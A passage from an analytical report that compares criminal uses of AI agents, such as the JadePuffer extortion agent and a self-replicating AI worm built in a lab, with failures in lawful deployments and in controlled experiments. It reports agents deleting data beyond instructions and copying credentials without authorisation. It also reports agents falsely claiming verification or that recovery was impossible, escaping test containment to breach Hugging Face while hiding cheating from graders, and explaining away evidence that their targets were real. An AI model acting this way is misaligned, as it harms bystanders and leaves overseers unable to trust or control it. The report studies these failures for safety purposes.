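A template would also explain the payment address. Developers have long printed this address as an example, so the operator is very unlikely to control it but could easily have pasted it in. Somebody does control the wallet and always moves deposits out immediately. It has received about 46 bitcoin over its history.

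Aaron Walton of Expel thinks the operator was unskilled. He considers the unsaved key and the missing payment address typical of an amateur, but an expert who delegated the job and never checked it would have left the same evidence. Walton also objects that many accounts apply the name JadePuffer to the software and lose sight of the person who directed it. He is right that this person is responsible, whichever of the three explanations is correct. Someone who sends an agent to extort a company is answerable for all the data it destroys, even if they didn't intend the damage and had meant to give the data back.

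### ENCFORGE as a partial test

An operator who wanted money would have had good reason to fix the key handling before the next attack, unlike one who wanted destruction. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported on 20 July that JadePuffer had returned with the same contact email and ENCFORGE, a program built to encrypt a victim's files.

Like professional ransomware, ENCFORGE encrypts the files and then locks the encryption key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can unlock it, so neither the agent nor the operator has to save the key during the attack. The ransom note tells victims to email for payment instructions, which avoids the problem with the Bitcoin address. The program only scans for files unless whoever runs it explicitly tells it to encrypt them. It can also resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice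 and corrupting it. Someone who wanted to destroy the files permanently would have had little reason to add these features.

The design therefore fixed the fault, but there is no evidence that the fix worked in practice. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE and failed. It then spent 5 minutes and 24 seconds writing tools to move ENCFORGE out of its confined environment and onto the underlying machine. Unless a later download succeeded, it had nothing to move. Clark presents this as impressive adaptation, and the tools were sophisticated, but the agent may also have been solving a harder problem before it had solved the simpler one of downloading the program. He doesn't report that ENCFORGE encrypted any files, or that anyone has decrypted files with the operator's private key.

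Clark nevertheless describes ENCFORGE as built to destroy AI models. It targets about 180 file types, including the main formats for trained models, and he estimates that rebuilding a company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000. But a high replacement cost also gives victims a reason to pay a ransom. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation predicts the main findings.

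| Finding | Agent error | Operator wanted destruction | Unskilled operator's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code did not save the key | Well | Well | Well |
| The payment address was a documentation example | Well | Fairly well | Well |
| The agent kept an encrypted copy and corrected the note | Well | Poorly | Well |
| The agent deleted databases it had not encrypted | Fairly well, if it relied on a false backup record | Well | Fairly well, if the template assumed a backup |
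| The next program had recoverable keys | Well | Poorly | Well |

Destruction is the least likely aim, though the evidence doesn't exclude it. The captured code doesn't show whether the fault came from agent error or a bad template, and both may have contributed. The operator's instructions could show which, but Sysdig never had them. Without them, it is also impossible to determine whether the agent went beyond its operator's intent. The repair doesn't prove that the operator noticed the fault independently, because Clark had already explained it in public.

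### Accidents before AI

Malicious software did unplanned damage long before language models existed, so an unplanned loss is not in itself a sign of a new danger.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally left it alone if it did. Morris worried that administrators would make their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres filled up with copies and stopped working. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, Morris and a friend sent instructions for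 killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Morris therefore lost control of a program that didn't use AI. An AI agent in its place might have noticed that the computers were slowing down and spread less aggressively, which a fixed rule can't do. It might also have found new ways into computers that administrators had already cleaned.

In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It exploited a Windows flaw for which a patch had been available for months. A security researcher largely halted the outbreak by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. The criminals could not reliably match payments to victims because they gave many victims the same few Bitcoin addresses.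 An AI agent could look for other ways in after defenders closed the first one. It could also track who had paid, which would make the extortion more effective but might help more victims get their files back.

NotPetya struck a month after WannaCry and caused more than $10 billion in damage. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software into the networks of multinational companies, and it also hit companies in Russia. It demanded a ransom, but the identification code it showed each victim was random, so it could not be used to recover the key. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military, and many analysts regard the ransom demand as a disguise. Broken key handling can therefore be deliberate, which is why the destructive explanation of JadePuffer deserved to be taken seriously. NotPetya's code contains little evidence of whether its makers cared about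 the foreign companies it reached. An agent has to choose among the machines it reaches, so its session log could show whether it recognised a bystander and what it did next.

JadePuffer's best-known mistake, losing the decryption key, sometimes happens in ordinary ransomware too. In 2015, a version of the Power Worm ransomware encrypted files with a random key that it never saved, because of a programming error. Tom's Hardware describes a fault in VECT, a more recent ransomware program, that overwrites information needed for decryption, so files larger than 128 KB stay lost even if the victim gets the key. AI may have written part of VECT's code, so Power Worm is the clearer example of such a mistake happening without AI.

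An agent makes such blunders less predictable. A fault in a shared ransomware program affects all its victims the same way, so researchers who find it can warn everyone that paying is useless. JadePuffer's agent wrote its code during the attack, so it might have saved the key at the next victim or made a different mistake. Neither that victim nor the operator could have told from the first case whether paying would work.

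### Who bears the damage

Operators' reasons to prevent collateral damage differ greatly depending on who suffers it. Unplanned losses to the victim are often bad for the operator too, as with the firewall outage at the Australian energy utility. The same applies to the databases JadePuffer's agent deleted, if the operator wanted a ransom. An accident is most plausible in these cases, because the operator had a selfish reason to avoid the damage.

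The victim's customers have less protection. Some of the databases on the JadePuffer agent's deletion list, judging by their names, held customer records, user accounts, invitations and loyalty points. Clark found no evidence that the data left the server, so the customers probably lost access and records but not their privacy. An operator would have had little reason to prevent this, and might have welcomed it as extra pressure on the company. In other cases customers are the target from the start, not collateral damage, as when the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software provider and took its customers' data.

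Agents have also created a fairly new class of victim, the owners of stolen AI accounts. Early on, JadePuffer's agent searched for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Running models on stolen keys is called *LLMjacking*, and Clark notes that it brings the attacker's costs close to zero. The owner gets the bill and may come under suspicion, and if the provider cancels the key, any lawful service that depends on it stops working. Clark shows that the agent searched for keys but not that it ran on stolen ones. The French-speaking political intruder described by Anthropic did run a whole campaign on stolen keys.

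Operators who steal keys can foresee these costs and evidently accept them, so the damage is collateral but not accidental. The theft may still lead to accidents elsewhere, because the bill is one of the few things that makes a careless operator check on an agent. If an agent that costs $30 an hour gets stuck in a loop from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, it runs up a bill of $1,890. A novice would notice that on their own credit card, but has no financial reason to notice it on someone else's. The agent may also keep running after the operator's own money would have run out.

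The operator's own losses are often the best evidence of an accident, since few people sabotage themselves. The clearest examples are JadePuffer's payment address and the file server that exposed the DeepSeek agent's operator. But this inference depends on knowing what the operator wanted. If JadePuffer's operator had wanted only destruction, losing the ransom would not have mattered to them.

### When nobody can recall the software

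Damage can be permanent even when the operator stays in control. JadePuffer's operator could presumably have stopped the agent at any time, but stopping it wouldn't have restored the databases. Harm is harder to limit if the software keeps acting and its operator can't stop it. JadePuffer's scheduled job was a mild example, since it only contacted the attacker's server.

Software that copies itself is a much more serious case. Let *R* be the average number of further machines that each infected machine infects before somebody cleans it. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and a single infection leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) infected machines, including the first, or two machines if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of vulnerable machines. A worm's author often cannot lower *R* after release, except with a stop command built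 in beforehand. Defenders can lower it by cleaning infected machines faster or by patching the flaw the worm uses. Patching works very well if the worm has only one way in, but much less well if it can find another.

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm whose goal was to take over as many machines as possible without human help. This was a laboratory experiment, not a criminal case, and the worm has never run outside an isolated virtual network. The network had 33 machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small connected devices, and the researchers had planted at least one weakness in each. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor. It started without a map of the network or a list of the weaknesses.

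Across 15 seven-day runs, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Its longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

No AI company could have shut the worm down, because it ran the model on machines it had taken over. Copies on machines without a suitable processor sent their queries to copies that had one, and switched to another if the first disappeared. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of failure, and that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines.

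The agent also rewrote its own code several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself, although nobody had told it to modify itself. This wasn't clearly overreach, because the changes served the goal and the researchers describe no instruction against them. By contrast, the worm could keep access to a machine by design, because the researchers had given it a tool for that.

A worm that rewrites its own code may be hard to recall. The researchers decided they couldn't rely on any protection within the agent's reach, so they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines. A criminal releasing a worm onto the internet would have no such outer layer. They could build in an expiry date, like the one in the malware from the Thai case, but the worm might remove it.

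The worm could spread easily through the test network because every machine was vulnerable, none ran active defences, and there were no internal divisions to slow it down. Even so, it took about five days to reach half the machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It also made no attempt to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that dividing up networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching would still block the worm's routes. Another weakness is that the worm needed graphics processors, and the experiment used a kind that is common in data centres but rare in ordinary offices. If defenders disconnected every infected machine that had one, the remaining copies could no longer plan.

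The same analysis suggests that a sufficiently widespread worm of this kind might keep running after its original attacker was gone, outside anyone's control. Whether this amounted to loss of control in the strict sense would depend on whether the worm retook machines faster than defenders could clean them. Morris's worm was also outside anyone's control, but administrators removed it within days.

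## Comparing criminal cases with failures in lawful deployments

Lawful users of AI agents have also lost data and received false reports. Some have found that their agents had broken into strangers' systems. If the criminal cases are early evidence of a general problem, at least some of these failures should have the same causes.

### The transfer rule

An agent's failure in a criminal case predicts failure in a lawful deployment to the extent that the two deployments share its cause. That cause could be the model, the agent framework (the program that connects the model to its tools), broad permissions, a vague goal or a lack of review. Failures caused by a malicious goal, indifference to victims or a model the operator chose because it doesn't refuse are specific to crime, so they don't predict failures in lawful deployments.

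Applying the rule means asking whether the same agent would still have failed if an honest person had given it an honest job with the same permissions. At the Australian energy utility, an attacker's agent replaced a firewall's entire configuration after a smaller change had failed. A network administrator's agent could make the same mistake during routine maintenance, so the case applies well to lawful deployments. In the Talos study, an agent staged a withdrawal from a Telegram app. That case applies poorly because the operator had prepared the agent for theft, which an honest user would not have done.

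Many failures have more than one cause. Suppose a criminal's agent destroys data because its goal was vague and its operator didn't care who got hurt. A firm that sets equally vague goals but cares about its customers has removed only one of the two causes. That prevents the failure if both causes were necessary, but not if the vague goal was enough by itself. Published records seldom show which is true, so most conclusions about whether a criminal case applies to lawful deployments are partial.

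The rule also works in only one direction. A firm may have causes of failure that no criminal has, such as an agent with legitimate access to all the firm's data, and studying more criminal cases would not reveal them.

Some of the lawful failures happened during ordinary work. Others happened while AI developers and a British government institute were testing how well agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The hacking tests produced the more alarming incidents, but agents in those tests were told to attack something, and in that respect they are closer to a criminal's agent than to one doing ordinary work such as fixing backups.

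### Deletions and false reports in ordinary work

The best-known early case dates from July 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building a program with an agent from Replit. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted his live database although he had ordered a freeze on all code changes. Lemkin says it then fabricated reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, when questioned, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part".

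This was clearly overreach, because the operator had explicitly forbidden changes. The agent evidently had the access it needed to delete the database, so the freeze was only an instruction. The agent's false report could have done as much damage as the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it told him the data could not be restored.

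Newer models still do such things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published with that model family in July 2026, describes several cases from its own offices. In one, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone, and stopped when the user objected. The published criminal cases contain no clear example of such an exchange.

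In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. In a third, a user asked it to keep a data-processing job running. The job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched for stored login tokens and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

OpenAI also tried to measure how common this was. It took records of real coding sessions inside the company, cut each one off partway, and had both Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 continue from the same point while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the final step from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, which is nearly the same as overreach. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in actual use inside the company,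 though the absolute rates were low. Sol never reached level 4, which would require the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The simulation was mostly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI attributes most of this conduct to agents being eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Prompts that stress persistence can make it worse, and the credential harvester in the Talos study gave an agent such a prompt. None of these causes depends on the agent being used for crime.

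Members of the public also reported losses after the release. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of the agent's admission that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which had emptied a database's tables. The investor Matt Shumer said he had lost nearly all the files on his Mac, and acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to the computer. These are users' own accounts, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about uneventful use. OpenAI also warns that its internal figures don't directly measure safety outside the company. Sol scored only slightly below GPT-5.5 on a separate test of whether models accidentally overwrite a user's work. The main change for the worse was Sol's greater tendency to take deliberate steps that nobody had requested.

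### Requests that leave the limits open

In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, who was now off the list.

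Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Andrew asked the agent to move him up the list. This affects whether the agent overreached, because asking if something is possible only invites the agent to look into it. A request to move up asks for a result, and removing someone is one way to get it, though most people would not expect a helper to choose that way. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, notes that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't undo it.

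Andrew could have added a rule against touching other people's bookings, but lists of prohibitions have gaps. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated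 it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits in its own web tool, or reached data that a website offered only to people who had a token or paid a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than its models' break-ins during hacking tests. But they are better evidence than the break-ins of what office agents will do, because the police-form task, at least, had nothing to do with attacking anyone.

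### Hacking tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and by 13 July they had compromised parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An independent review by the evaluation organisation METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

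The agents were trying to cheat. Some of their tasks may have been impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those unsolved tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to join in. OpenAI found that the models behind the attack had taken similar shortcuts during training and been rewarded for them, which reinforced the habit. The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, though OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

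OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the package service, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack a day later.

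OpenAI's staff saw these signs but underestimated them, whereas a criminal who never reads the logs would have missed them. The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself. According to Fortune (2026), the company had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Every prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had given it access. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the "flag", the hidden information it had to retrieve. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

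The models reacted very differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.
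- An internal research model broke into one company's application, realised that the target was real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had changed its mind. It now describes "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also says it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

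In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar takes a security professional's view and treats both companies' incidents mainly as failures of containment. He is right that a properly closed network would have prevented them, and Anthropic agrees about its own. An open network made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real. One likely reason is that nobody had told it which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues to the record that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often.

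The third set of tests took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which in August 2026 reported 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Because one agent took most of the actions, the number of runs is a better measure of how often models went out of scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. Sol did so in one of 35, and the five other models in none of their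 44.

Six in 141,006 is about 0.004 percent, and much of the gap between the two reviews' rates probably comes from differences in opportunity. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet for two challenges, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI hadn't told them to stay off it. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of tests and several models, and in most runs the agent may never have had a reason to look outside the test. Neither rate can serve as an estimate for an ordinary workplace. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and later replayed the scenario to investigate (AISI, 2026).

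### Pairing the cases

The table pairs each lawful case with the criminal case whose mechanism is most similar. The comparison is valid if the same cause could plausibly explain both failures, and not valid if the criminal case has an explanation specific to crime or involves no comparable failure.

| Mechanism | Lawful case | Closest criminal case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive shortcut | Sol deletes three virtual machines the user hadn't named | An agent replaces the energy utility's whole firewall configuration | Holds |
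| Destructive shortcut | Replit's agent deletes a database during a freeze | JadePuffer's agent deletes databases | **Fails:** extortion or sabotage explains the criminal deletion |
| False report of success | Sol records a calculation as verified | The espionage campaign's agent reports findings it had made up | Holds |
| False report about recovery | Replit's agent says that recovery is impossible | JadePuffer's agent records a backup that nobody has found | Holds in part: the operator's plan may have contained the error |
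| Scope left unstated | The gym agent removes a stranger from a waiting list | The Telegram-app agent renames a victim's bot | Holds in part: a hacker persona may explain the renaming |
| Scope left unstated | Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | The DeepSeek agent chooses its own targets | **Fails:** the operator wanted it to find targets |
| Scope left unstated | Haiku 4.5 sends police an invented tip | None | **Fails** |
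| Continued action despite warning signs | Mythos 5 explains away evidence that the internet is real | The bulk-mail agent explains away evidence that recipients never signed up | Holds in part: a human reassured the bulk-mail agent |
| Continued action despite warning signs | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face to solve their tasks | An agent can't take over a video-streaming server | **Fails:** the criminal's agent recorded its failure |
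| Continued action despite warning signs | Mythos 5 pressures a software maintainer | None | **Fails** |

The first pair of cases is the most convincing. Each agent had permission to make a change, found that it couldn't do so as planned, and took a more drastic step without asking. One agent was working for a ransomware affiliate and the other for an OpenAI employee, and they ran on models from different developers. The first agent's malicious goal explains why it was inside the utility's network, but not why it risked the whole configuration. OpenAI's explanation for Sol's behaviour, that it reads its instructions too permissively, would explain the first agent's actions on the firewall equally well.

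The evidence on false reports of success also applies to lawful deployments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) noted that Claude sometimes fabricated results for its operators, who had good reason to want accurate ones. The fabrications didn't serve the operators' malicious purpose, so something else must have caused them, and Sol's unverified equation suggests that the same cause is present in legitimate research.

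The gym agent and the Telegram-app agent both ran on OpenClaw, and both seem to have tested what they could do by trying it on a live system. If the framework or the habit of testing on real targets caused what happened, other OpenClaw users should expect the same. But the Telegram-app agent's operator had told it to behave like a criminal hacker, while Andrew had only asked for help with his gym classes. His case is more informative for lawful users because a criminal persona can't explain what his agent did.

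People gave Mythos 5 a false description of its situation by mistake, and the bulk-mail agent's operator lied to it about its situation. Both models noticed that something was wrong, then came up with their own reasons to continue. The bulk-mail agent's operator also reassured it, but Mythos 5 continued without reassurance from anyone during the run. This suggests that an honest firm that describes a task wrongly can't count on the agent to correct the mistake, even if the agent notices it.

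Some pairs fail because conduct that counts as a failure in a lawful deployment counts as obedience in a criminal one. The DeepSeek agent may be just as inclined as Opus 4.7 to treat any reachable company as an acceptable target, but its operator wanted victims and didn't mind which, so the tendency would never show up as a fault. An intruder would usually also be glad if the agent deceived a stranger. Criminal logs are therefore of little use for detecting a habit of harming outsiders, which matters a great deal to a lawful firm. The failed pairs don't show that criminals' agents lack this habit.

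Even the comparisons that hold up call for some caution. Comparing ten lawful incidents with dozens of criminal ones will turn up resemblances, and a resemblance shows only that a shared cause could explain both. The dates also don't fit well with the idea that criminal cases give early warning of lawful failures, because Replit's agent deleted a database and misreported the chances of recovery about a year before the JadePuffer and energy utility cases became public.

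### Differences that cut each way

A lawful firm usually has backups, which make a destructive shortcut less damaging. Lemkin's case shows that a backup helps only someone who knows it exists and doesn't take the agent's word for whether it works. Backups also often miss the most recent work, which is what Sol's user may have lost. And they don't protect people outside the firm. Andrew, for example, had no way to restore a stranger's place on the waiting list.

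Lawful operators also keep logs they can search. Anthropic eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which no investigator could do for a criminal's agents. But these searches found problems long after they happened. The fourth incident happened in January and wasn't found until August, because the first search missed the relevant transcripts. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by its first disclosure hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

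A clearer advantage of lawful deployments is that they have a named owner who can tell affected people what happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace exposed credentials, and Anthropic notified the organisations its models had entered. A criminal whose agent accidentally destroys someone's data is unlikely to tell the victim what happened.

Customers' agents also run with safeguards that the hacking tests left out. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the research model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the tests included the instructions and agent program that customers use. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. One kind of monitor would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything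 was simulated. Criminals try to avoid such safeguards, so on this point their cases exaggerate the danger to lawful firms. But safeguards against hacking may not catch a careless deletion, which requires no hacking.

Other differences make lawful deployments more dangerous. An intruder's agent often starts with one stolen password and has to gain further access itself, whereas an employee's agent can start with access to everything the employee is allowed to open. Shumer's agent deleted his files without using an exploit. OpenAI's test agents built their message board with a shared credential that the company had given them for downloading software. In Bouke's formula, legitimate access raises the probability that an out-of-scope attempt takes effect, even if nobody has broken a rule. A firm that cares about its customers but gives an agent access to all their records has more to lose from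 one mistake than most intruders do.

Lawful users also tend to have the newest models. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models in the criminal cyber cases it reported in September 2026, while its own worst incident involved Mythos 5, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Newer models can be more or less reckless than older ones. Sol overreached more often than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic says that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models and that two of the latest, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, show the least. A firm that switches models could therefore see its risk rise or fall, and it can't predict which from criminal cases involving older models.

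For the most capable agents, failures at laboratories may foreshadow criminal use, rather than the reverse. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and expects attackers to copy the method deliberately. By comparison, BOSSAI's twelve agents still depended on a man to paste reports from one to another.

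## Checking the shared causes against controlled experiments

The attacker's agent that knocked out an energy utility's firewall and the OpenAI agent that deleted the wrong virtual machines seem to have failed in the same way. But the two agents had different goals, models, permissions and supervisors, so we can't tell from the resemblance which of these mattered. The firewall might have stayed up if the attacker had watched more closely or had named the exact setting to change, but nobody can rerun the intrusion to find out. In a laboratory, researchers can give agents the same job many times and change only one condition.

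### What an experiment has to hold fixed

To test whether vague goals cause overreach, an experimenter keeps the model, tools, permissions and task the same and changes only the wording of the instruction. To test whether weak oversight causes it, they keep the wording the same and change whether a human reviews the agent's steps. The task has to be lawful, because otherwise a criminal goal could explain the result.

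The agent also needs a permitted way to finish. If it can succeed only by breaking a rule, the experiment measures only the narrower question of whether it prefers disobeying to failing. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases for *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, each with a permitted route that is enough to finish the task and a tempting forbidden shortcut. For 86 percent of the tasks, they observed at least one run that succeeded without breaking a limit.

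Agents' reports can be false, so the experimenter should judge a run by what changed in the system. Each condition also needs many runs, because the same agent can respond differently to the same instruction. Two causes may do harm only in combination, so changing one condition at a time could make both look harmless. A *factorial* experiment avoids this by testing every combination.

### Vague goals

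Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested the effect of vague goals directly. They wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and 32 versions of the instruction for each task. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do, while the software environment and the correct action stayed the same. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

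Across five combinations of model and agent program, agents made at least one of these errors in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. Unclear targets caused most of the changes to wrong objects. When an instruction referred to "the old one" and several objects fitted, agents often guessed. They were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a similar result from 91 matched pairs of tasks, in which agents exceeded their authorisation about as often when this would directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it would not.

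This is good evidence that vague wording causes errors, but not all these errors are overreach. An agent that deletes the wrong branch after a bad guess may simply be incompetent, while one that empties a folder to remove a single file has done more than it was asked to do. The percentages also depend heavily on the tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf*, agents exceeded their authorisation in only 19 percent of 6,864 runs.

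Ji and colleagues conducted every run with approval prompts off, so their study reproduces a common criminal setting but can't show how much approvals would have helped. Approvals may help less than their designers hope. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests, though many of those requests were presumably harmless.

### Missing limits

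Some criminals never give their agents limits, but an agent can also lose limits it once had. A model can read only so much text at a time, so on a long job the agent program periodically replaces the full record with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. The summary usually keeps the finished and remaining work, but it can leave out the limits on what the agent may do.

*The Missing Boundary*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Zhuque Lab, switched three conditions on and off in a simulated workplace: pressure to finish, a summary that omitted the limits, and the availability of a forbidden action. It tested all eight combinations on six kinds of work with five models, for a total of 1,200 runs. The agent always had a permitted way to complete the task.

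When a forbidden action was available, the agent took it in 9 percent of runs if it could still see its limits and in 55 percent if the limits were missing. When no forbidden action was available, the design guaranteed a rate of zero. The researchers emphasise how strongly the two conditions interact, but the comparison between 9 and 55 percent is more informative.

A further experiment covered ten new kinds of work, always with pressure and an available forbidden action. Agents broke their limits in 62 percent of 250 runs when the summary omitted the limits, and in none of 250 runs when the limits stayed visible. In four of these kinds of work, compaction itself did not cause violations, since agents never broke a limit that the summary preserved. They broke it in 87 percent of runs when the summary left it out.

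Agents ignored visible limits in 28 of 300 runs in the first set of tasks. Calling the other violations disobedience is questionable. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of some live software and then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary mentioned the restoration but not the approval, and the agent went ahead in all 25 runs. A human colleague working from the same notes might have done the same.

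The experiment therefore shows that agents readily use powers that nobody has told them are off limits. It is much weaker evidence of whether they defy limits they know about. A criminal's agent with no written limits is in much the same position as these agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was too when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip, because its rules did not mention forms.

### Pressure to finish

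Tencent's researchers also found that pressure increased violations less than missing limits did. When limits were missing and a forbidden action was available, pressure such as a tight deadline raised the violation rate from 49 to 61 percent. One of the five models became slightly more careful under pressure. Averaged over all conditions, pressure added only about three percentage points.

The pressure was far harsher in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 report by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Irregular built a network for a fictional firm and gave agents based on ordinary commercial models three office jobs. In one, a lead agent had to get information from an internal wiki through an "analyst" agent. The lead's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have the analyst work around obstacles creatively. When the analyst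 reported that it lacked permission to open the document, the lead kept demanding results. Although no human had mentioned hacking, the lead eventually ordered the analyst to exploit weaknesses in the wiki, and the analyst broke in.

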